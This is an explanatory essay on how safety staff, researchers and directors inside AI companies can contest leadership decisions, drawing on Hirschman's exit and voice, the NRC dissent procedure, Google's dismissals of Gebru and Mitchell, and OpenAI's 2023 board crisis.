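# When safety staff and whistleblowers can contest leadership decisions inside AI companies

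## What it takes to oppose a decision inside an AI company

Safety staff at an AI company work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its AI systems. They test models before release, look for ways people could misuse them, and study how models behave when nobody seems to be watching. Some occasionally conclude that a decision by the company's leadership (its executives, and its board where the board sides with them) is itself dangerous, such as releasing a model too early or cutting a safety project's computing power. Safety staff rarely have the authority to overrule such a decision. Whether they can contest it depends largely on things the leadership controls, such as staff pay, access to test results and the route a complaint takes.

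### Who decides, and who sees the danger first

In most AI companies, the chief executive has the final word on what to train, how to divide computing power among teams and when to release a model. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but directors are usually part-time and get most of their information about the company from the executives they supervise. Companies differ in who picks the directors. Google's AI research is part of Alphabet, a listed company whose founders hold most of the votes. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects part of the board. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a commercial business under the nonprofit.

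Some companies have a safety committee, either on the board or as an internal group of executives and researchers who review test results before a release. The committee has real power if it can hold back a release, but if it only advises the chief executive, it has as much power as the chief executive chooses to give it. Its influence also depends on whether members hear from the researchers who ran the tests or read a summary by the team that wants to launch. Safety staff usually report, through one or two managers, to executives who are also responsible for meeting the launch date.

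Employees tend to see evidence of danger before anyone else does. A model can exist inside the company for weeks or months before the public can use it, and during that time employees may be the only people who can read the test results and training logs. An outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that examines models, sees only what the company agrees to show it. Governments are even less well placed to judge the risks. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note that government agencies are short of qualified technical people and that judging a system's risks often requires deep familiarity with it. They advocate stronger legal protection, but their point here is hard to dispute.

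An insider who sees the evidence first can still be wrong. A researcher may know one alarming test result well but little about the safeguards another team has built since. Leadership may also have looked at the same result and judged the danger to be smaller.

### Four ways to object

An employee who thinks a decision is dangerous can oppose it inside the company, for example by writing a memo, refusing to do a particular task, appealing to the board or signing a joint letter. Internal dissenters keep their jobs and access, and can usually discuss confidential details freely with colleagues who already know them, but leadership still makes the decision.

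An employee who resigns withdraws their labour and loses access to new information on the same day. If they give no reason, outsiders cannot tell whether they left in protest or for a better job.

Some people warn the public when they resign. This puts the company's reputation at risk and may reach legislators, customers and the colleagues who stayed. But people who honor a confidentiality agreement can usually speak only in general terms, so the public cannot check their claims.

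Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Wilson and colleagues divide recipients into the employer, government bodies, and the public, including the press. A report to the board may be both internal dissent and whistleblowing. Unlike a general warning, whistleblowing discloses specific information, which exposes the whistleblower to legal risk. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee from an anonymous survey who thought going to journalists anonymously might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel had one existed.

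### How the threat to leave affects the argument

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of the choice facing members of a declining organisation. They can leave (exit) or complain and press for change (voice). Loyalty keeps people from leaving for a while, which gives voice time to work.

Threatening to resign can give employees influence over a decision, but they lose that influence once they leave. Suppose that four members of a ten-person safety team believe a planned release is dangerous. They can tell leadership that they will resign if the release proceeds, and that the company will need months to replace them. For the threat to carry weight, leadership has to believe that they would leave, that their leaving would hurt the company, and that they would stay if it gave way. If leadership proceeds and the four resign, they can no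 longer use the threat. The six who remain are the ones who minded least, so fewer people will object to the next dangerous release. Hirschman worried that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation loses its most active critics when it most needs them.

He also described how people who stay can lose influence. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War inside President Johnson's administration settled into the role of house dissenter. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely and discounted them. It was easy to ignore an official who would never resign. Safety staff run a similar risk because the company hired them to raise objections.

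Hirschman also noticed that people cannot always escape a problem by leaving. A customer who dislikes a restaurant can eat elsewhere, but a researcher who thinks a model could harm the public is still part of that public after resigning. The researcher therefore has a reason to keep opposing the decision, either from inside the company or after leaving.

Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* generally treated voice as a burden and exit as free of one. He reconsidered his view of voice in a later essay with the same title, which described how the burden can become a benefit. A researcher who joined a company to make AI safer may well see arguing as part of the job's purpose. The book's view of exit also fits AI companies badly, since leaving one can cost an employee a fortune. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a more recent reply to readings of Hirschman, argues that leaders respond both when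 members can leave easily and when they can't leave at all, and that the problem lies between those two cases. Its argument is about public goods and political leaders, so it applies to companies only by analogy. Still, an employee who could leave, but at great expense, seems to be in that middle position.

### Pay, contracts and dismissal

AI companies pay much of a researcher's compensation in equity (shares or share-like units) that vests, meaning the employee earns it gradually. Suppose a company grants a new researcher equity worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. After eighteen months, $1.5 million of it has vested. If she resigns or the company dismisses her then, she normally forfeits the other $2.5 million. If the company has tripled in value since the grant, the forfeited part is worth $7.5 million, so an employee who risks her job by dissenting has more to lose when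 the company is growing quickly.

An employee with valuable vested shares can still be unable to pay a lawyer, because shares in a private company have no public market and the company can usually restrict their sale. Staff often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale of their shares to investors. The company can influence when the sale happens, how much each person may sell and whether former employees may take part.

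Two contract terms limit what people may say. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing the company's non-public information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Confidentiality has a legitimate use in stopping rivals from obtaining a company's methods by hiring its staff, but non-disparagement is harder to defend on those grounds. OpenAI's exit papers once tied a non-disparagement clause to vested equity, a practice the company dropped after it became public. Few employees will risk their savings on how a court might rule, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by a legal research group, notes that a broad agreement deters people even where a court might refuse to enforce it.

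Most US employees also work "at will", which means their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. Wilson and colleagues count forty-four states with a public-policy exception, under which courts protect some whistleblowers from dismissal. But courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer violated, and a dangerous AI release may not violate any. Some legislatures have since written protections specifically for AI staff.

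### Six conditions

Six conditions largely determine how hard safety staff can push.

The first requirement is skills that are hard to replace. Few people can train or evaluate the most advanced models, and leadership has reason to listen to those who can. Leadership can reduce their leverage by hiring people with overlapping skills, requiring thorough documentation, or moving safety work away from anything a launch depends on. It can increase their leverage by putting safety researchers in charge of systems the company cannot do without. Scarce skills alone are not enough, because an impatient executive may not mind losing work that mainly delays releases.

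Staff who oppose a decision need access to information because an objection without evidence is easy to dismiss. Leadership can widen access by letting safety staff test early versions of a model and read incident reports from other teams. Restricting documents to those with a "need to know" can be an honest precaution against theft, but it can also keep critics uninformed.

An independent channel lets staff raise a concern without the people it is about being able to block it, read it or punish them for it. A hotline that reports to the chief executive is not independent if the complaint is about the chief executive. Leadership can create an independent channel by giving staff direct access to independent directors or an outside body, and can undermine it by choosing who handles the concerns or filtering which ones reach them.

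Opposing a decision also takes savings, computing power, time and legal help. Researchers often have to run large experiments to show that a danger is real, and leadership allocates the computing power. Time can matter as much as money. When the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett complained of retaliation, the federal investigation took nearly four years, as Wilson and colleagues recount, and three more years passed before lawyers took his deposition. A company can ease this burden by setting aside working hours and independent legal advice for people who raise concerns, but it can also hold out longer than they can.

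Protection from retaliation covers dismissal, demotion and any other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. The difficulty is usually proving the motive, because an employer who wants to remove a critic can cite poor performance or a breach of the rules. A stated reason that hides the real one is called a pretext, but the stated reason may equally be true, since critics also break rules. Leadership can strengthen protection by having someone outside the employee's chain of command review any dismissal that follows a complaint. Milder harm is harder to police. Another respondent in the anonymous survey expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

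Finally, it helps to act with colleagues. After a second Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died, ten more employees went public. Wilson and colleagues observe that each had seen hazards but had not known of the others, so the company could deal with each complaint separately. Staff can use open internal forums to find out who shares a worry, but strict separation between teams makes this harder. A threat to leave is also more serious when many staff make it, because a company can replace one researcher far more easily than a whole department.

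### A formal procedure for dissent: the US nuclear regulator

An AI company that wants to give dissenters a proper hearing could borrow from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion programme lets staff challenge the agency's positions. Management Directive 10.159 (NRC, 2023) sets out the rules in detail.

Almost any employee or contractor may file, alone or with others. The main exceptions are the commissioners and certain political or confidential appointees. The filing must concern a position the agency has already adopted, because a separate "non-concurrence" process handles drafts. The filer describes the position, explains what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency keeps it, and proposes alternatives. Normally the filer must first have discussed the matter with management. Filings cannot be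 anonymous, but a manager may file on behalf of someone who wants to keep their name from the other participants.

A programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement screen the filing and may try to settle the dispute informally. If that fails, they set up a panel in consultation with the filer and the official who will decide. The panel normally has three members, one from a list the filer supplies. Its chair is a senior official, normally from outside the office that will decide the case, and may not be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. If possible, the panel should not include anyone who helped form the contested position. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the filer, interviews anyone it needs to, and may call on outside experts, such as those at the national laboratories. It is not to consider the filer's motives.

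The panel's report is not binding. The head of the office that issued the contested document normally makes the decision and must give written reasons. An employee who disagrees may appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Contractors cannot appeal. The first decision-maker then submits a statement of views. The appeal does not require a new panel, and its outcome cannot be appealed further.

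| Stage | Who acts | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Programme manager and director of enforcement | 10 |
| Informal settlement, if tried | Filer and decision-maker | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | Programme manager, director of enforcement, decision-maker and filer | 10 |
| Review and report | Panel | 75 |
| Decision | Normally the head of the office that issued the document | 30 |
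| Filing an appeal | Employee | 15 |
| Ruling on the appeal | Executive director or commissioners | 77 from filing |

Filers may work on their case during paid hours, and the rules forbid retaliation. They also keep their right to go to the agency's inspector general or to Congress. In return, they must carry out the decision if they lose.

The programme only partly meets the definition of an independent channel. Other people screen filings, so the head of the contested office cannot simply dismiss one. But that official reads the filing, helps choose the panel, decides the case and has the final say on how much of the file the public may see. In an older example, Leeds (2008), the director of the office that regulates reactors, used the memo *Ad Hoc Review Panel* to appoint three colleagues to examine a complaint about how staff were closing a long-running safety issue. When the case went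 to appeal the following July, Leeds wrote the statement of views, which was one page long according to the document list released by the NRC (2010).

The process can also be too slow to affect the decision under dispute. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute over the Palo Verde plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators had exploded during a test. The licence allowed ten days of operation with a single generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, the agency approved, and staff filed differing opinions. Under the 2023 targets, a first decision on such an opinion can take up to 135 business days, or about 27 weeks, while the 62 days would have ended in about nine weeks. The rules require senior officials to act "as appropriate" on an immediate danger, but they do not automatically suspend the contested decision while the panel works. An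 AI company that plans to release a model next week would leave even less time for a review.

The available evidence on whether the programme works is mostly about whether staff dare to use it, and it is discouraging. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, only 15 percent of the agency's workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through the programme. The share who said that fear of reprisal would keep them from disclosing a suspected violation of law rose every year from 2010, to 13 percent in 2015. The group is a long-standing critic of the regulator, and the 15 percent figure may partly reflect the programme's rules, which make filing a last resort after informal talks. But concern about reprisal also comes from inside the agency. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After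 Dissent* (2014) quotes a report on the staff's experience, which warned that the mere perception of negative consequences can deter people from speaking. Renee Pedersen, the programme's former manager, wrote a 100-page internal study of reprisal. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, took it as confirmation of the problem.

NRC records show that the agency reported to Congress on its follow-up to the study. The 2023 rules introduced the informal settlement stage and took account of participants' feedback, but improving the programme was still on the agenda of a workshop that informed the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). Surveys of willingness to file cannot show how often a filing changes a decision, or whether the changed decisions are safer, but they suggest that a detailed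 procedure, paid time and a written ban on reprisal are not enough to make people feel safe filing.

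## Google's Ethical AI team and the right to publish, 2020–2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen researchers who looked for social harms in AI systems, including Google's own. They worked mostly by persuasion, sometimes successfully. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gmail's Smart Reply feature tended to use male pronouns for engineers. A team member raised this informally with an engineer on the product, and after further discussion the feature stopped using gendered pronouns. The team also helped persuade Google to offer only a narrow face-recognition service, which identified public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold far broader ones. But product teams often had no engineers to spare for this work, and Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for safeguards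 herself.

The team mainly did research, and it needed Google's permission to publish. In late 2020 Google refused permission for a paper on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. By the end of February 2021 both of the team's leaders had lost their jobs.

### The order to withdraw the paper

In September 2020 forty Google employees, none of them from the Ethical AI team, met to discuss the future of language models. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, and they began work on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other Google colleagues. The seven authors reviewed earlier work on the energy used in training and on the biases in text collections too large for anyone to check. They reported no new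 experiments.

Google's leadership knew about the paper early. In October Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told Gebru that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department about it, as well as Marian Croak, an executive on a review panel that Google had set up after staff protests over military work. According to a letter by Google employees reported by VentureBeat (2020), a subject expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, approved the paper, and nearly thirty colleagues assessed it before it entered the formal approval system.

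In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president above Bengio, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. By Gebru's account, Kacholia told her that product leaders and others in the company had judged the paper unacceptable. Gebru had about a week, until the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru without sending it to her. Gebru noted complaints that the paper was too bleak and treated some topics "casually", but no specific edits. She never learned who had written the document. Without being able to read it herself, she sent back six pages asking how the authors might revise the paper. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator's procedure requires the deciding official to give a dissenter written reasons.

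On 1 December she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her departure would not destabilise her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women in her division, accusing Google of silencing marginalised voices. She urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody acted on them, and to consider outside pressure, such as from Congress. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the full text of this email and of Dean's later message to staff.

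Kacholia rejected the terms the next day and wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She also cited the message to the mailing list as conduct inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

Google said Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. The two sides largely agree on the sequence of events. Gebru said she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them and ended her employment immediately. "Firing" seems more accurate, since she had asked for time and had not yet set a date. But Google's leaders used her threat to leave as a reason to end the argument.

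### Google's reasons

Dean told staff in writing that the authors had broken Google's review rules, which required two weeks to review a paper. He said they had shared this one a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. He also said it described the environmental cost of large models but ignored later research on making them more efficient, and raised the problem of bias without covering recent work on reducing it. Dastin and Dave (2021), in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, report that at a staff meeting in February he also objected to data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru defended the citation.

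The complaint about the deadline is weaker than it seems, because Dean acknowledged in his own message that someone had approved the paper for submission, and whoever did so shared responsibility for the haste. His objections to the content may have been partly right even though the conference's reviewers accepted the paper, since peer reviewers can miss a bad number. But authors normally fix missing citations by adding them, and Gebru had asked for the chance to revise. Other Google researchers told Simonite that they could usually work through managers' objections to a paper.

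Google said managers withheld the written criticisms from Gebru because they feared she would spread them around the company. Her message to the mailing list makes that fear easier to understand, although she sent it after they had refused to give her the document. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision, but it remains unclear who first objected to the paper and why. Some employees suspected that the objection was meant to protect a commercially promising technology. Others suspected rival responsible AI teams, which had closer ties to Google's products. None of Google's stated reasons explains why it demanded that the paper be withdrawn rather than revised.

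### Mitchell's dismissal

After Gebru left, Mitchell criticised Google publicly. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she also wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she believed showed discrimination. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021, saying she had triggered an internal security system, and dismissed her on 19 February.

Google accused Mitchell of several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company, according to its statement in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* reported that Google also said investigators and a review committee had recommended discipline. Mitchell wrote that she had acted to raise concerns about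 race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

Both accounts could be true, because someone collecting evidence of discrimination may copy files she has no right to take. To judge whether the stated reason was a pretext, an outsider would need to know which files Mitchell moved and how Google had treated other employees who moved similar ones. Google's statement covered neither. The timing and her public criticism are grounds for suspicion, but they don't show that Google would have kept a less outspoken manager who did the same thing. OpenAI also cited the handling of information when it dismissed researchers in 2024 and 2026.

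### What the protest achieved

An open letter backing Gebru had signatures from 1,600 Google employees and more than 2,600 outside supporters by 7 December 2020. Nearly 2,700 employees had signed by a later count. In a separate letter that Bloomberg (2020) obtained, members of Gebru's team asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, for an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's removal from their line of management. They wrote of Kacholia, "We have lost trust in her as a leader."

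They got part of what they asked for, but Google did not reinstate Gebru. Fortune (2021) reported that in February Google put Croak in charge of ten teams, including theirs, and that Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers, according to a person familiar with the change. Staff heard about Croak's appointment a day after the press did.

Pichai had promised in December to look into Gebru's departure. Google closed the inquiry on the day it dismissed Mitchell and declined to disclose the findings. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) lists the accompanying changes: Google would tie part of the pay of vice-presidents and above to diversity goals, simplify the approval of research papers, hire more people to work on keeping staff, and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures. Dean apologised for handling the situation without enough sensitivity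 but did not say that withdrawing the paper had been a mistake.

Google also lost some goodwill outside the company because of the protest. The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and the academic Luke Stark turned down a $60,000 grant. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai. In May Dean admitted to a "reputational hit", and Google announced plans to double its AI ethics research staff to 200, without giving a timeline, according to Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021).

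None of this changed Google's plans for language models, which the paper had questioned. The company soon announced that they would play a larger part in its search engine and voice assistant. Thousands of people had signed a letter in protest, but their signatures did not deprive Google of the staff it needed to build those products. A few employees quit, including Bengio, who went to Apple, and David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at Google. The company said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and that the Ethical AI team was a small part of that effort.

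### How publication review controls information

A Google researcher who finds a fault in a Google system can tell the product team, which may not want to hear it. Regulators, customers and independent scientists might also act on the finding, but the researcher's duty of confidentiality usually rules out telling them directly. Researchers ordinarily reach these groups with the company's consent by publishing a paper. The people who approve papers can therefore decide whether anyone outside the company learns about the fault.

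Companies have good reasons to review papers, such as protecting trade secrets and correcting legal or technical errors, but a reviewer can use the same power to hide a finding that embarrasses the company. Reuters reported in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) that Google had added a further layer of review months before the dispute with Gebru. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis, China, self-driving vehicles or bias in Google's own services. Three employees said the policy began in June 2020. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through it.

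Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. One was about recommendation systems, like those that choose videos on YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version instead described how they could promote accurate information and fairness, and its authors had removed every reference to Google products.

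In another case, the researchers had shown that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. They exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers before Google let them publish. One author, Nicholas Carlini, later wrote to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He said the lawyers had also required the researchers to delete the finding about copyrighted content and references to Google technology. Google denied trying to control the tone and said its lawyers had edited the paper thoroughly because it used some legal terms inaccurately. That could explain removing a word such as "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it does not explain well why "dangers" became "risks".

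Google had less control over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper because two of its authors worked elsewhere. Bender gave the draft to MIT Technology Review (2020) within days of Gebru's departure, and the paper came out at the conference in 2021. It listed four names: Bender, her student Angelina McMillan-Major, Gebru and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Mitchell said through a lawyer that the company had ordered her real name removed. The three other Google authors were not listed, so readers could not tell how many of the company's specialists had shared the concerns.

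Outside co-authors could still publish this paper because it relied on published research. They would be much less able to publish test results from an unreleased model, which they could not see without the company's permission.

Google promised to make its review easier to follow. At the February staff meeting, Dean called the sensitive-topics process "confusing" and said he had asked a senior research director to clarify the rules. Another executive said that a questionnaire would identify risky projects and that most papers would need no extra vetting. But a Google source told Simonite that sensitive or commercial projects would need more input from lawyers and product teams, so people with a stake in the products would still have a say over what researchers published.

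### Tighter publication rules at DeepMind and OpenAI

Google has since moved most of its AI research into Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported stricter vetting of papers there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind was now holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

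The reported aim was to keep an advantage over competitors, which an embargo on new methods directly serves. That is an ordinary commercial reason and need not involve suppressing criticism. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. If so, the rules also kept unwelcome results from people who might want to use those models.

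A similar complaint arose at OpenAI over research on jobs and the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist on its economic research team, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that in a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's possible economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

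OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal memo, also covered in Futurism's *Closed Book*, arguing that OpenAI should take on hard subjects but also build solutions to the problems it raised. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it could also give managers a reason to hold back a paper describing a harm that no one can yet remedy.

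The evidence against OpenAI is thinner than the evidence against Google. Reuters saw a draft of the paper on recommendation systems, which it could compare with the published version, and Carlini's email about the edits to his own paper. The case against OpenAI rests mainly on Cunningham's message and Wired's unnamed sources.

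## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023

Gebru and Mitchell had no formal power over the executives they opposed, but the four directors who opposed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were a majority of the board and could legally dismiss him. They did so on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four had agreed to give up their seats.

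OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits humanity. They were free to make decisions that cost investors money.

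Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever joined these three to form the majority that dismissed Altman.

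### What the directors knew

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission for profit. After a three-week trial in 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding on 18 May and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case ended before jurors could weigh its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, so the court never decided whether Altman had misled the board.

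Toner's main complaint was that Altman had kept the directors uninformed. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said he had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright. Her best-known example was that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to PYMNTS, she also said that he had not disclosed his involvement in OpenAI's startup fund and had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. McCauley gave similar testimony at the trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

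The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds. The South China Morning Post noted that the launch was relatively quiet. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, later argued that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. The complaint about safety processes is more serious, because part-time directors have few other ways to learn whether those processes work.

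### Sutskever's memo

The board's most detailed evidence came from Sutskever. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, which the online post *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part, he explained how he had compiled it. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever took his concerns to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, and one or all of them asked him for screenshots.

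Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI's three outside directors a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The outside directors were close to an independent channel, since they did not report to Altman and could dismiss him if Sutskever voted with them.

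Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had already complained to Altman herself. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field) describes a September 2022 document in which Murati told him that "constant panic" was creating chaos and asked him to raise his concerns with her directly. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. She described her concerns as "completely management related".

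In a passage of the memo that dealt directly with safety, Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon thought on a question involving GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced that November, and the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed models before release. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever said he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

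Sutskever had also repeated a claim that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from a colleague and told Sutskever, who had not checked it with the colleague.

In the memo, Sutskever suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he recalled no discussion with the other directors about contacting them. He said he had not approached them himself because it had not occurred to him, though doing so might have alerted Altman. Murati could speak first-hand about what Altman had told her, which covers a good part of the memo, but nobody seems to have checked the rest before the vote.

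### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that he defended his record under heavy questioning from Musk's lawyer. OpenAI's defence of him rests largely on an investigation by WilmerHale, a law firm that a special committee of the new board hired in December 2023.

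OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

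Taylor, by then the board's chair, cited these findings when Toner's interview came out, but they don't contradict her. Directors who can't rely on what they are told about safety checks have reason to worry about safety, even if no particular product alarms them. And removing Altman may have been wise even if his conduct did not require it. Toner and McCauley responded to the review with a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

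OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's findings (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot see what the firm concluded about the individual allegations. The committee's two members, Taylor and Summers, got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. That is a reason for caution about their independence, though Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt it.

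### How the board lost control

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no advance notice. He later testified that he never received "a specific answer" about the reasons, according to the Financial Times article *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*.

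The directors depended heavily on Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence and now had to hold the company together. Toner testified that Murati did not want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she seemed uninterested in telling her team about her own part in it. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Many of the examples the directors could have made public would have pointed to her as the source. Altman and Brockman did not have this constraint, and McCauley testified that the board heard reports of them calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

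OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent. She had a point in principle, since a nonprofit set up to make AGI beneficial should not preserve a company that makes AGI more dangerous. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he did not think they had arisen.

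Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

By Sunday night Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, and offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had prepared a subsidiary within 24 hours, with nearly $25 billion to match the staff's pay and equity, according to The American Bazaar.

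On Monday employees sent the board a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and saying they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. More than 700 of 770 employees had signed by that evening, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). By the end of the day 747 had signed, or 97 percent, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023). Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, which left only three directors defending the decision. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Before the dismissal he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

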